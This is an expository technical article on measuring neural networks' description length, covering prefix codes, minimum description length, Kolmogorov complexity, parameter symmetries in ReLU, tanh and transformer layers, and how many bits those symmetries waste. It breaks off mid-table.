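# Parameter symmetries and the choice of basis in measuring the description length of neural networks

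## What does it mean to measure the description length of a network?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the outputs fit some data. The description length of a network is the number of bits needed to specify it to a receiver who already knows the code. Engineers care about it because they want models to fit on small devices, and researchers also use it to judge whether a network has learned a simple rule or many special cases. But many different settings of the weights compute the same function, and a compressor can give each of them a different length, so the result depends partly on which setting training happened to reach. How much this matters depends on what the length is meant to describe.

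### Codes and probabilities

A code assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to each object that a sender might transmit. Prefix codes, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, are convenient for sending codewords one after another. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the example of four symbols A, B, C and D with codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. A receiver who reads 0111010110 from left to right can decode it only as ADABC.

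Kraft's inequality limits how many codewords can be short. A prefix code with codeword lengths l₁, l₂, … exists exactly when 2^(−l₁) + 2^(−l₂) + … ≤ 1. These terms can be treated as probabilities, so a probability model can be turned into a code by giving an object of probability p a codeword of about −log₂ p bits. In Bédard's example, eight horses race, four with winning probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the other four with 1/64 each. Codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 4 bits for the first four horses and 6 bits for each of the others report the winner in 2 bits on average, while codewords of equal length take 3. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the code still works, but its codewords are longer on average than necessary.

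The same method gives a length to a network's weights. Suppose that every weight is −1, 0 or 1 (rounding weights to a small set of values is called quantisation), and that sender and receiver have agreed on probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for these values. A zero takes 1 bit and any other weight takes 2 bits. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, two hidden units and one output, which has six weights. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise. One hidden unit has incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weight 1. The other has incoming weights 1 and 1 but outgoing weight 0, so it contributes nothing to the output. The network computes max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Its weights have probability (1/4)⁵ × 1/2 = 2⁻¹¹ under the agreed probabilities, so their length is 11 bits.

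A codec is a fixed encoder and decoder that turn weights into bits and back. Here it consists of three codewords and an agreed order for the six weights. A different codec that used 2 bits for every value would need 12 bits.

### Hinton and van Camp's proposal

The idea of penalizing a network for the number of bits needed to describe its weights goes back to 1993, when Hinton and van Camp proposed it in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* as a way to reduce overfitting. They imagined a sender who has both the inputs and the correct outputs of a data set, and a receiver who has only the inputs. The sender trains a network with an architecture agreed on in advance, then transmits its weights and, for each case, the discrepancy between the network's output and the correct one. The receiver runs the network on the inputs and adds the discrepancies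 to recover every correct output exactly.

This is a two-part code: bits for the model, plus bits for the data given the model. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes the total as L(H) + L(D|H), for a hypothesis H and data D, and the principle in his title recommends the hypothesis with the smallest total. For a network with weights w that predicts labels y from inputs x, it comes to

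−log₂ p(w) − Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w).

The sum on the right is the usual training loss for a classifier, measured in bits. The only contentious term is p(w). If sender and receiver assume that the weights come from a bell curve centred on zero, the number of bits needed to send a finely rounded weight is a constant plus a term proportional to the weight's square. Minimising the total then amounts to training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Hinton and van Camp found this wasteful because it gives every weight the same precision whether the network needs it or not. They preferred noisy weights, which a sender can transmit in few bits using bits-back coding, a method that recovers the bits used to make an arbitrary choice.

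In a small experiment, they trained a network with 521 weights on 105 cases to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules, each described by 128 numbers. With no penalty on the weights, the squared error on test cases was 0.967 times that of always guessing the mean. Ordinary weight decay reduced this ratio to 0.317, and the new method reduced it to 0.286. But for the new method to work this well, they had to phase in the description length of the weights gradually during training. When they included it in full from the start, the optimiser made all the weights equal and negative and used the output's bias term to predict the mean. That useless network had the shortest total description of all, which they called "a serious embarrassment" for either the principle or their way of describing weights.

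The second possible cause seems at least as likely. The minimum description length principle needs a code for hypotheses. As Grünwald points out, the same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, so the procedure could be arbitrary.

*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) collects figures that show how widely description lengths can vary. MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, has 60,000 training labels, and sending them without a model takes 199 kilobits. A two-part code that stores each weight as a 32-bit number needs more than 8,600 kilobits. Published network-compression methods reduce this to just over 400 kilobits, which is still twice the length without a model. A variational code, which relies on the bits-back argument, takes 22.2 kilobits. The shortest code takes 4.1 kilobits and never transmits the weights.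 Instead, the receiver retrains the network as the labels arrive and uses it to decode the next batch. The networks also differ, so this isn't a clean comparison of codes, but the lengths vary by a factor of about two thousand even though the labels are the same.

### Three lengths for one network

It helps to keep three quantities apart.

- L(w) is the length of one particular weight setting w under a given codec. This is what a compressor reports.
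- L\*(f) is the shortest length, under the same codec, among all the weight settings that compute the same function f.
- K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length of the shortest program that computes f in some fixed general-purpose programming language.

In the toy network, L(w) is 11 bits. Setting the idle hidden unit's incoming weights to zero reduces the length to 9 bits without changing the function. No other setting gives a shorter length, because the function needs both inputs and one outgoing weight, so L\*(f) is 9 bits.

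The three quantities stand in a fixed order:

K(f) ≤ L\*(f) + c ≤ L(w) + c.

The constant c is the size of a program that contains the decoder and the instructions for running the architecture. Prepending this program to the compressed weights gives a program for f, so the shortest program for f can be no longer than the two combined.

Both gaps can be large. Closing the one between L(w) and L\*(f) means searching over equivalent settings. A laptop can check all 729 settings of six three-valued weights, but a hundred such weights have about 5 × 10⁴⁷. Training doesn't automatically do this search either. In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) built by hand a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) that solves an algorithmic task with highly compressible weights. This solution scored well on their training objective, which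 includes the length of the weights, but standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to find anything like it.

The gap between L\*(f) and K(f) comes from regularities that a program can exploit and the codec cannot. A network that repeats the same step in twelve layers has to store it twelve times, and a codec that treats weights independently counts it twelve times, whereas a program could store the step once and repeat it in a loop. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) proves that this gap vanishes in relative terms for looped transformers, an idealised class of networks that apply the same block repeatedly and have fixed-precision weights. Locating each of a network's k nonzero weights takes roughly log₂ k bits, or about k log₂ k bits in total. Musat shows how to pack a K-bit program into about K/log₂ K nonzero weights, so locating them all takes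 K bits to leading order. The theorem does not cover ordinary fixed-depth networks, and it concerns the best possible weights, which training is not guaranteed to find.

So a measured length is an upper bound on K(f), up to the constant, and no better experiment will change that, because K is uncomputable. Bédard proves this by supposing that some program could compute K. A second program could then use it to search for the first string with complexity above B. The second program needs only about 2 log₂ B bits plus a constant, which for large B is less than B, so the string would have a description shorter than its supposed minimum. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, add that one can approach K from above by running more and more programs for longer and longer, but that any computable lower bound on K stops growing at some fixed value. Compressing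 a network to 9,000 bits therefore puts an upper limit on the complexity of its function, while failing to compress it shows very little.

Most measurements also change the network slightly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, define compressibility as how much one can compress a model before its loss rises by a chosen tolerance. The resulting length bounds the complexity of a function close to the original, which may be much simpler than the original itself.

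### The additive constant

K(f) depends on the programming language, but the invariance theorem limits how much. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest programs for an object differ by at most a constant, which is the same for every object. Bédard gives the example of LISP and Python. A LISP program can consist of a Python interpreter followed by the shortest Python program, so the shortest LISP program is longer than the shortest Python program by at most the size of the interpreter. The same argument works in reverse.

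For a long object the constant is negligible. In a passage that Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff quote, Kolmogorov guessed that reasonable choices would differ by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, and concluded that the complexity of *War and Peace* is effectively unique. For a small network, the constant can matter. At 2 bits per weight, Hinton and van Camp's 521 weights take about 1,000 bits, so a shift of several hundred could reverse a comparison. In the toy case, the weights take 9 bits and the ten-character expression max(a-b,0) takes 80 bits as ordinary text, but the weights look shorter only because the decoder already contains the architecture.

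The theorem also sets no limit on the size of the constant. *LT^2C^2*, a 2013 paper on the complexity of short sequences, notes that for any given sequence some machine makes it minimally complex. Similarly, a decoder could have one trained network's weights built in and need only a single bit to output them. *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012) gives the standard remedy of counting the decompression instructions in the total. A simpler precaution is to fix the codec before looking at any weights and use it for every network under comparison. The constant then cancels when one measured length is subtracted from another, although K might still rank the two functions in the opposite order.

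### Why interpretability researchers care

Interpretability researchers try to work out what algorithm a trained network carries out. Urdshals and colleagues give the basic reason that compression is relevant to this, which is that two networks can reach the same loss, one by memorising the training data and the other by a general solution that takes far less information to store. The half of this claim about memorisation has a solid argument behind it. Suppose a network reproduces 60,000 random labels, each one of ten digits. Its weights and the decoder must together take up at least about 199 kilobits, because they describe the full list of labels, which almost certainly has no shorter description. A measured length well below that rules out memorisation of such a list.

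What remains isn't necessarily a clean algorithm, but some researchers still build on the connection. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces a method that splits a network's weights into simple components and minimises the description length of the components used on each input. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) treats a shorter description as a mark of a better explanation. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) cautions that a short description of the parameters a network uses on some input is not the same as a short description of the computation it performs with them.

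### What people count in practice

Few of these studies write out an actual message. They count something easier that ought to move with the length.

The simplest proxy is the number of nonzero weights, but it leaves out the bits needed to specify their positions. Picking out 100 nonzero entries among 10,000 takes about 800 bits, or 8 per entry, in addition to the bits for their values. Another proxy is rank. A matrix of rank r with m rows and n columns is the product of an m × r matrix and an r × n matrix, so a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of rank 10 can be stored as 20,000 numbers instead of a million. A third proxy is quantised size, the number of weights times the bits kept for each. Urdshals and colleagues measured it on the Pythia language models, up to 6.9 billion parameters, and found that it tracked the local learning coefficient, a measure of how fast the volume of nearly equally good weights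 shrinks as less extra loss is allowed.

Another measure is compressed size, the number of bytes in the file that a full compression pipeline produces. *Minimal Random Code Learning* (Havasi, Peharz and Hernández-Lobato, 2018) describes the usual pipeline, which sets small weights to zero, rounds the rest to a few shared values, and gives more common values shorter codewords. The minimum length this last step can achieve, in bits, is the number of weights times the entropy of their histogram, which is the average of −log₂ p over the weights, where p is the fraction of weights that share a given weight's value. This length depends only on the histogram, so randomly shuffling the entries of a weight matrix ruins the network but doesn't change its length under such a code.

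Rank is the only one of these proxies that doesn't depend on the coordinates used to write a matrix. Multiplying a sparse matrix by a typical rotation removes nearly all its zeros, spreads out the histogram and makes the file larger, but doesn't change the rank. If the next matrix in the network undoes the rotation, with nothing nonlinear in between, the network still computes the same function.

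## Which changes to the weights leave the function unchanged?

Most neighbouring matrices in a network have a nonlinearity between them, so rotating one and undoing the rotation in the next usually changes the function, but smaller families of changes leave it the same. A change to the weights that preserves the output on every input is a parameter symmetry. All the weight settings that a family of symmetries can reach from a given setting form that setting's orbit.

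Consider a network with one hidden layer,

f(x) = W₂ σ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Each row of W₁ holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit, and each column of W₂ holds a unit's outgoing weights. The vectors b₁ and b₂ are constants called biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each coordinate separately. If σ returned its input unchanged, one could pick any invertible matrix A and replace W₁ with AW₁, b₁ with Ab₁, and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. The network would still compute the same function, because A⁻¹ and A would cancel. With h hidden units, A has h² entries to choose.

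With a real nonlinearity, A ends up inside σ and A⁻¹ outside it. To cancel them, one has to be able to move A through σ, which means finding an invertible matrix B with

σ(Az) = Bσ(z) for every vector z.

Then W₂B⁻¹ can replace W₂. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, a survey by Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), derives the familiar symmetries of such networks from this one equation.

### Permutations, signs and scales

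Let P be a matrix that reorders the hidden units. If σ acts on every coordinate in the same way, then σ(Pz) = Pσ(z), so the change W₁ → PW₁, b₁ → Pb₁ and W₂ → W₂P⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged. Each unit keeps all its weights and only moves to a new place in the list. There are h! possible orders for h units.

Flipping the signs of a unit's bias and its incoming and outgoing weights is enough to preserve the network's function when the activation function is odd, meaning σ(−z) = −σ(z). The standard example is tanh. If D is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are each 1 or −1, then tanh(Dz) = D tanh(z) and D is its own inverse, so the change W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁ and W₂ → W₂D leaves the function unchanged. A layer of ten tanh units therefore has 2¹⁰ × 10!, or about 3.7 billion, combinations of order and sign. The logistic sigmoid satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) instead, so flipping a unit's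 signs also requires adding its old outgoing weights to the next bias.

The toy network's activation function, max(z, 0), is called ReLU. For any c > 0, max(cz, 0) = c max(z, 0), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by c and dividing its outgoing weights by c leaves the network's function unchanged. In the toy network, the unit with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weight 1 could instead have 10, −10 and 0.1. For a whole layer, the change is W₁ → DW₁, b₁ → Db₁ and W₂ → W₂D⁻¹, where D is now diagonal with positive entries. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts h free scaling factors and h! orders for each hidden layer, and notes that rescaling fails for sigmoid and tanh. For example, tanh(2z) and tanh(z) both level off at 1, so neither can be a constant multiple of the other.

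Many current language models use a gated layer called SwiGLU, which computes W_d(swish(W_g x) ∘ W_u x), where ∘ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate and swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. According to *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026), the layer's function stays the same if one reorders the hidden coordinates in all three matrices, or rescales the rows of W_u and divides the matching columns of W_d by the same factors. These factors can be negative, since nothing nonlinear acts on W_u x alone. The rows of W_g can't be rescaled in this way, because swish(cz) is not a multiple of swish(z).

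A few symmetries need no compensating change in other weights. Zhao and colleagues give the example of batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's values across a batch of examples, so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive constant has no effect. Similarly, the softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, gives the same result if every score shifts by the same amount, so adding the same vector to the output weights of every class leaves the probabilities unchanged.

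### Why rotations fail inside a hidden layer

For example, in two dimensions, ReLU maps z = (0, −1) to the zero vector. Rotating z by 45 degrees first gives about (0.71, −0.71), which ReLU maps to (0.71, 0). No matrix B turns the zero vector into (0.71, 0), so the next layer cannot undo the rotation.

The general argument isn't much longer. Suppose ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for all z.

1. Let z be −1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere. The right-hand side is zero, so the left-hand side is too, and column j of A has no negative entries. This holds for every j.
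2. Let z be 1 in coordinate j and 0 elsewhere. The equation now gives column j of B, which equals column j of A.
3. Suppose some row of A has positive entries p and q in columns j and k. Let z be 1 in coordinate j, −t in coordinate k and 0 elsewhere, with t > 0. The right-hand side doesn't depend on t, because ReLU removes the negative coordinate. But the left-hand side has an entry max(p − tq, 0), which falls as t grows. This is a contradiction.

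So each row of A has exactly one positive entry and zeros elsewhere. Since A is invertible, it must be a permutation combined with positive rescaling. Step 1 already excludes any rotation that isn't a permutation, because such a rotation has a negative entry.

In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which matrices pass through several common nonlinearities. Their general theorem states that, under mild conditions on the nonlinearity σ, every such matrix is a permutation matrix multiplied by a diagonal matrix. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2024) restates this theorem and adds the case of tanh.

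| Nonlinearity | Matrices A that pass through | Matrix B on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| none | any invertible matrix | A |
| sigmoid | permutations | A |
| tanh | permutations with sign flips | A |
| ReLU | permutations with positive rescaling | A |
| exp(−x²/2), up to a constant | permutations with sign flips | A without its signs |
| x^d, for d of 2 or more | permutations with nonzero rescaling | A with each entry raised to the power d |

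A hidden layer with such a nonlinearity has a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out one set of coordinates. Godfrey and colleagues prove that the ReLU symmetries are exactly the linear changes that map the positive coordinate axes to one another. In an experiment on a small image classifier, they transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. As the algebra predicts, the network lost much less accuracy when the transformation was a random permutation with rescaling than when it was a random rotation.

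They suggest that this could justify the habit of interpreting individual hidden units. By contrast, *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), a notebook page, argues that if networks have anything like the rotation freedom of linear models, then a unit that represents one feature is an accident of initialisation, since an equivalent network has no such unit. This objection holds in the linear parts of a network but not for a ReLU layer, where, as the table shows, no exactly equivalent network mixes the units by a rotation.

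A codec can still encode a ReLU layer's weights in rotated coordinates, such as the Fourier basis for networks that do modular addition, and rotate them back when decoding. This changes only how the weights are described, so the rotation doesn't have to be a symmetry of the network.

### Attention

A transformer keeps a vector, called the residual stream, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Each layer in turn reads this vector and adds to it. Attention layers move information between tokens, using several parallel units called heads. From a token's vector x, a head computes a query W_Q x, a key W_K x and a value W_V x. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much of the second token's value the first one receives, and a matrix W_O converts the result into a change to the residual stream.

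So W_Q and W_K affect the output only through the product W_Qᵀ W_K, and W_V and W_O only through W_O W_V. There is nothing nonlinear inside either product. For any invertible matrices U and C of the right size, the following changes cancel:

- W_Q → UW_Q and W_K → U⁻ᵀW_K, where U⁻ᵀ is the inverse of the transpose of U;
- W_V → CW_V and W_O → W_O C⁻¹.

If the head's queries, keys and values have 128 coordinates each, U and C each have 16,384 entries. Reordering the heads also leaves the function unchanged. A low-rank matrix stored as a product of two factors has the same kind of freedom, because inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between the factors doesn't change the product.

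The way a model encodes word order can restrict the choice of U. The original transformer added a fixed vector for each position to the input, which leaves all these symmetries in place. Most current language models instead use rotary position encoding, which splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each pair. The product becomes W_Qᵀ R W_K, where the rotation R depends on the distance between the two tokens, so U has to commute with R for every distance. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, show that this leaves only a rotation and a scale for each pair. With 128 coordinates, that reduces the free numbers in U from 16,384 to 128. The choice of C is unaffected because R does not appear between W_V and W_O.

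*GaugeQuant* (2026) looks for rotations that make models easier to quantise. It counts only the angles in the query and key matrices, treats them as too few to be useful, and works with the value and output matrices instead. Those matrices also have less freedom than the number of heads suggests in grouped-query attention, a common design. Several query heads share one set of keys and values, so they also have to share one C.

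*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that in interpretability, if a function-preserving change of weights alters a quantity, that quantity is a property of the weights and not of the function. Its example is a method that saves memory by discarding tokens according to the angles between the tokens' keys. Even with rotary encoding, U can stretch different pairs of coordinates by different amounts and so change the angles. The method could therefore discard different tokens in two networks that compute the same function.

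By the same test, L(w), the length of one weight setting, is a property of the weights. Yao and colleagues accept the reply that training produces one particular setting, and that facts about it are still facts. But they would want such a fact to hold across training runs before anyone attributes it to more than a single run. It seems reasonable to ask the same of compressed sizes.

### The residual stream

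The residual stream has a symmetry that involves nearly every matrix in the model at once. Before each layer reads from the stream, many transformers apply RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its length (up to a constant). A rotation S doesn't change lengths, so RMSNorm(Sx) = S RMSNorm(x). Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, use this to prove that the following changes, made together, preserve the function:

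- multiply the embedding matrix, which supplies the initial vectors, by S;
- multiply every matrix and bias that adds to the stream by S;
- multiply every matrix that reads from the stream, including the final output matrix, by S⁻¹ on the side where the vector enters.

We can prove this by following a vector through the model. It starts as Sx instead of x. After RMSNorm, the first layer multiplies it by S⁻¹ before any nonlinear operation, so the layer computes the same thing as before. The layer's output is then multiplied by S, and adding it to Sx gives S times the old sum. The same happens at every layer until the output matrix removes the S. All layers have to use the same S because they add to the same vector. Methods that use a different rotation for each layer, as SliceGPT does, need extra matrices along the residual stream, which changes the architecture.

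In practice RMSNorm also multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale factor, and a rotation doesn't commute with unequal scale factors. The remedy, described in *QuaRot* (2024), is to absorb the factors into the next weight matrix before rotating, so that the normalisation step only divides by length.

Older transformers often use LayerNorm, which first subtracts the mean of the coordinates. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that general rotations then fail to preserve the function, because subtracting the mean singles out one direction by removing the component along the all-ones vector. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) describes the remaining vectors as points on a sphere inside the hyperplane perpendicular to the all-ones vector. Rotations within that hyperplane are still symmetries once the scale factors have been removed.

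Ashkboos and colleagues recover the remaining rotations by converting the model. They change the embedding and every matrix that adds to the residual stream so that the mean is already subtracted, and they absorb the scale factors into the matrices that read from the stream. This reduces LayerNorm to RMSNorm, so any rotation leaves the function unchanged. The rotated weights would not work in the original architecture, because LayerNorm would subtract the wrong component. A codec that exploits these rotations therefore has to include the converted architecture in its decoder.

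### Coordinates that training makes special

In trained models, the coordinates of the residual stream have special meaning, even though any rotation of the stream gives an equivalent model. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) ruled out LayerNorm and rounding errors as the cause and provisionally attributed this to Adam, the standard optimiser for language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient. Because it does this separately for each weight, the choice of coordinates affects training even though it doesn't affect the function.

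Later experiments support this explanation. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer* reports that the residual stream of a 12-million-parameter language model, trained on simple stories, had a privileged basis when trained with Adam but not with plain stochastic gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a small problem of fitting a matrix as a product of two factors. Permuting the shared coordinates of the starting factors and flipping their signs did not change the matrix that Adam found, but a general rotation changed it by about a third of its size. Gradient descent found the same matrix in every case, up to rounding. The rotation didn't make Adam systematically better or worse at recovering the true matrix.

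Training therefore doesn't pick weights at random from their orbit. Two models could compute equally simple functions and still have different description lengths because they were trained with different optimisers.

### When is the list complete?

So far these are symmetries that people have found. Whether there are others depends on the architecture, and the best-understood case is a tanh network with one hidden layer. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, describes a theorem that Sussmann proved in 1992. If two such networks compute the same function and neither is reducible, one can turn one into the other by reordering units and flipping signs. A network is reducible if any of these conditions holds:

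- a unit has outgoing weight zero;
- a unit has incoming weight zero, so its output is constant;
- two units have the same incoming weight and bias;
- two units have incoming weights and biases that are exact negatives of each other.

Sussmann also showed that a network is reducible exactly when a smaller one can compute the same function. The weights of a reducible network can change in more ways without changing the function. A unit with outgoing weight zero can have any incoming weights, and if two units always have the same output, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters. The equivalent weight settings of an irreducible network are isolated points. Farrugia-Roberts proves that if a network is reducible, any two equivalent settings are connected by a path of straight segments along which the function stays the same.

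Reducible networks matter for compression, although mathematicians often set them aside because a random choice of real-valued weights almost never gives one. Zeros and repeated values shorten a network's description. In the toy ReLU network from the previous section, for example, 22 of the 729 possible settings compute max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Swapping the two hidden units connects each setting to only one other and never changes the length under the agreed code. The 2 bits saved earlier came entirely from the freedom to choose the idle unit's weights.

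Fefferman and Markel extended the result to tanh networks of any depth in 1993, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net from Its Output*. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that certain ratios of weights are not simple fractions. Random real numbers satisfy this, but weights rounded to a few values usually don't, so the theorem usually doesn't apply to heavily quantised networks.

Zhao and colleagues report that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries unless two units switch on and off along the same boundary. Networks with more layers can have other symmetries, and *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick, 2023) describes four ways these can arise.

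- A unit in a later layer may never activate. If all its incoming weights and its bias are negative, its output is always zero, because the units that feed it are never negative. Small changes to its weights then have no effect.
- Two units in consecutive layers may never be active on the same input. The weight between them is then irrelevant.
- A later ReLU may set to zero everything that distinguished some of the earlier parameters.
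- The outputs of a layer may all lie in a plane. The next unit's weights can then tilt in ways that make no difference within that plane.

None of these cases requires an exact coincidence. In the first case, every nearby setting also has an idle unit. But Grigsby and colleagues prove that if no layer is narrower than the input, there is a positive-volume set of settings with no hidden symmetries.

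To estimate how common these hidden symmetries are, they generated 5,000 random networks of each size and measured the functional dimension, the number of independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the function. The symmetries reduce this dimension. Among networks of depth 4 with input and layers of width 5, 10 and 15, the dimension was as large as possible in 25%, 48% and 66% of cases, respectively. At depth 6, it was as large as possible in only 1%, 3% and 5%. These percentages are lower bounds, because the method can underestimate the dimension, and they describe networks before training. Still, they suggest that hidden symmetries are normal in deep, narrow networks.

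*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) found sets of weight settings that compute the same function but that the known symmetries don't connect. A search along the orbit can therefore miss the weights with the shortest description, so it gives only an upper bound on L\*(f).

Tran and colleagues prove that their list of symmetries for attention is complete for a single layer, with or without rotary encoding. The theorem requires every matrix in every head to have the highest possible rank, and the heads to differ in how they match queries with keys. Pruning a head to lower rank breaks the first condition. Tran and colleagues know of no complete list for a whole deep model.

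### Equivalence on the data, and equivalence on a computer

The changes described so far preserve the output on every possible input. Many more preserve it on a particular data set. In MNIST, the corner pixels are blank in every training image, so the weights attached to them can take any value without affecting the training predictions. Those weights would affect the output for an image with ink in a corner. Zhao and colleagues distinguish these data-dependent symmetries from exact ones, and from changes that preserve only the average loss and may alter individual predictions.

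Which of these changes to allow depends on the purpose. Hinton and van Camp's receiver only needs the correct outputs for the inputs it has, so the sender may use any weights that produce them. Matching the outputs on those inputs isn't enough for someone who wants to know what algorithm a network carries out. Setting the corner weights to zero makes the file shorter, but the file then describes a different function.

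Two separately trained networks usually agree only in this weaker sense, if at all. Godfrey and colleagues connected the early layers of one image classifier to the later layers of another through a matrix. When they restricted the matrix to the exact ReLU symmetries (permutations with positive rescaling), accuracy fell by less than about 10% at most layers. A general matrix did better, so the symmetries account for much of the difference between the two networks, but not all of it.

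Symmetries that are exact in theory may not hold exactly on a computer, because weights are stored with limited precision and the order of additions can affect the result. With 8 significant binary digits, as in the common BF16 format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 twice to 256 therefore gives 256, while adding the two ones first gives 258. Reordering hidden units can change an output in this way, although hardware often keeps sums at higher precision. Rescaling can also introduce rounding errors. Multiplying a weight by 3 usually requires rounding, whereas multiplying by 2 changes only the stored exponent, provided the number stays in range.

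For this reason, Koike-Akino rescales SwiGLU layers only by powers of two when searching for exact equivalents, then checks the stored model by running it. The strictest category requires zero difference in every sampled output. A looser one accepts errors below a fixed threshold. Changes that only approximately preserve behaviour on real text count separately.

Rotations are the hardest to represent exactly, because each new weight combines many old ones and nearly always needs rounding. If a codec allows only the values −1, 0 and 1, a typical rotation produces weights outside that set, and rounding them to the nearest allowed value changes the function. Permutations always keep the weights within the set, as do sign flips where the nonlinearity permits them.

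## How many bits does symmetry waste, and how can they be recovered?

When several weight settings compute the same function, a codec that sends one of them also spends bits on specifying which one. Suppose there are C such settings and the codec gives each of them the same probability p. Sending any one takes −log₂ p bits. But a receiver who only needs the function can use any of them. Together they have probability Cp, so an ideal code for the whole set would need only

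−log₂(Cp) = −log₂ p − log₂ C

bits. The other log₂ C bits describe a choice that makes no difference. He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024) give this argument in *Getting free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, then recover some of the wasted bits from real language models.

When the settings that compute a function have different probabilities, the function's probability is their sum. In the toy ReLU network, 22 settings compute max(x₁ − x₂, 0). Two take 9 bits, twelve take 10 and eight take 11. Their probabilities sum to 5/256, so an ideal code for the function takes about 5.7 bits. This is less than L\*(f), the 9 bits of the shortest single setting, because the original codec reserves separate codewords for the other 21. In general, the ideal length lies between L\*(f) − log₂ C and L\*(f).

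### Reordering hidden units

The n different hidden units in a layer can be ordered in n! ways. For 512 units, log₂ 512! is about 3,875 bits, or 7.6 bits per unit. If the neighbouring layers also have 512 units, each unit has 1,024 incoming and outgoing weights, which take 16,384 bits at 16 bits per weight. The order accounts for about 0.05% of those bits. Even at one bit per weight, the share would be only 0.7%. The share falls as layers get wider, because doubling the width doubles the number of weights per unit but adds only about one bit per unit for the order. In a tanh layer, sign flips waste one more bit per unit.

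The saving is smaller if some units are identical, since swapping them changes nothing. Kunze, Severo and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy Coding of Unordered Data Structures*, give the exact saving as log₂ n! minus the logarithm of the number of reorderings that leave the object unchanged. A water molecule's three atoms can be listed in six orders, but only three are distinct because the two hydrogen atoms are interchangeable, so the saving is 1.58 bits instead of 2.58. Similarly, if pruning has zeroed all the weights of 100 of the 512 units, the saving falls from 3,875 bits to about 3,350.

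Ignoring order saves a much larger fraction of the bits when the reordered items are small. Kunze and colleagues compressed collections of small molecules, represented as graphs with atoms as nodes, and reduced the size by 46%, from 2.11 to 1.14 bits per edge. For social networks they saved 26%. An atom in such a graph takes only a few bits to describe, so its place in the list accounts for a large share of the total. A hidden unit with a thousand weights takes many bits to describe, as an image does, and Severo, Townsend and colleagues (2021), in *Compressing Multisets with Large Alphabets using Bits-Back Coding*, expect only marginal savings for collections of images.

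### Rotations

Rotations waste more, because they are continuous. To count the free numbers in a d × d rotation, one can build it column by column. The first column must have length 1, which leaves d − 1 free numbers. The second must also have length 1 and be perpendicular to the first, which leaves d − 2. Continuing to the last column, which has no freedom except its sign, gives a total of

(d − 1) + (d − 2) + … + 0 = d(d − 1)/2.

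At d = 4,096 this is 8,386,560, about half the number of entries in one square matrix of that width.

The number of equivalent settings is finite on a computer because weights have limited precision. If each weight has δ bits, an orbit with k free numbers passes close to roughly 2^(kδ) storable settings, so log₂ C is about kδ. Each free number therefore wastes about as many bits as one stored weight uses. At 16 bits per weight, a rotation of width 4,096 wastes about 134 million bits, or 17 megabytes.

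That is less than it sounds, because language models are large. A transformer with the dimensions of Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has 32 layers, a residual stream of width 4,096, 32 attention heads of 128 coordinates in each layer, and 11,008 hidden units in each SwiGLU layer. In a model of this size, the symmetries from the previous section waste roughly the following amounts.

| Symmetry | Waste, in millions of 16-bit numbers |
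|---|---|
| one rotation of the whole residual stream | 8.4 |
| an invertible matrix between values and outputs in every head | 16.8 |
| a rotation and a scale for each pair of query and key coordinates | 0.13 |
| a scale for every SwiGLU unit | 0.35 |
| the order of the SwiGLU units | 0.26 |

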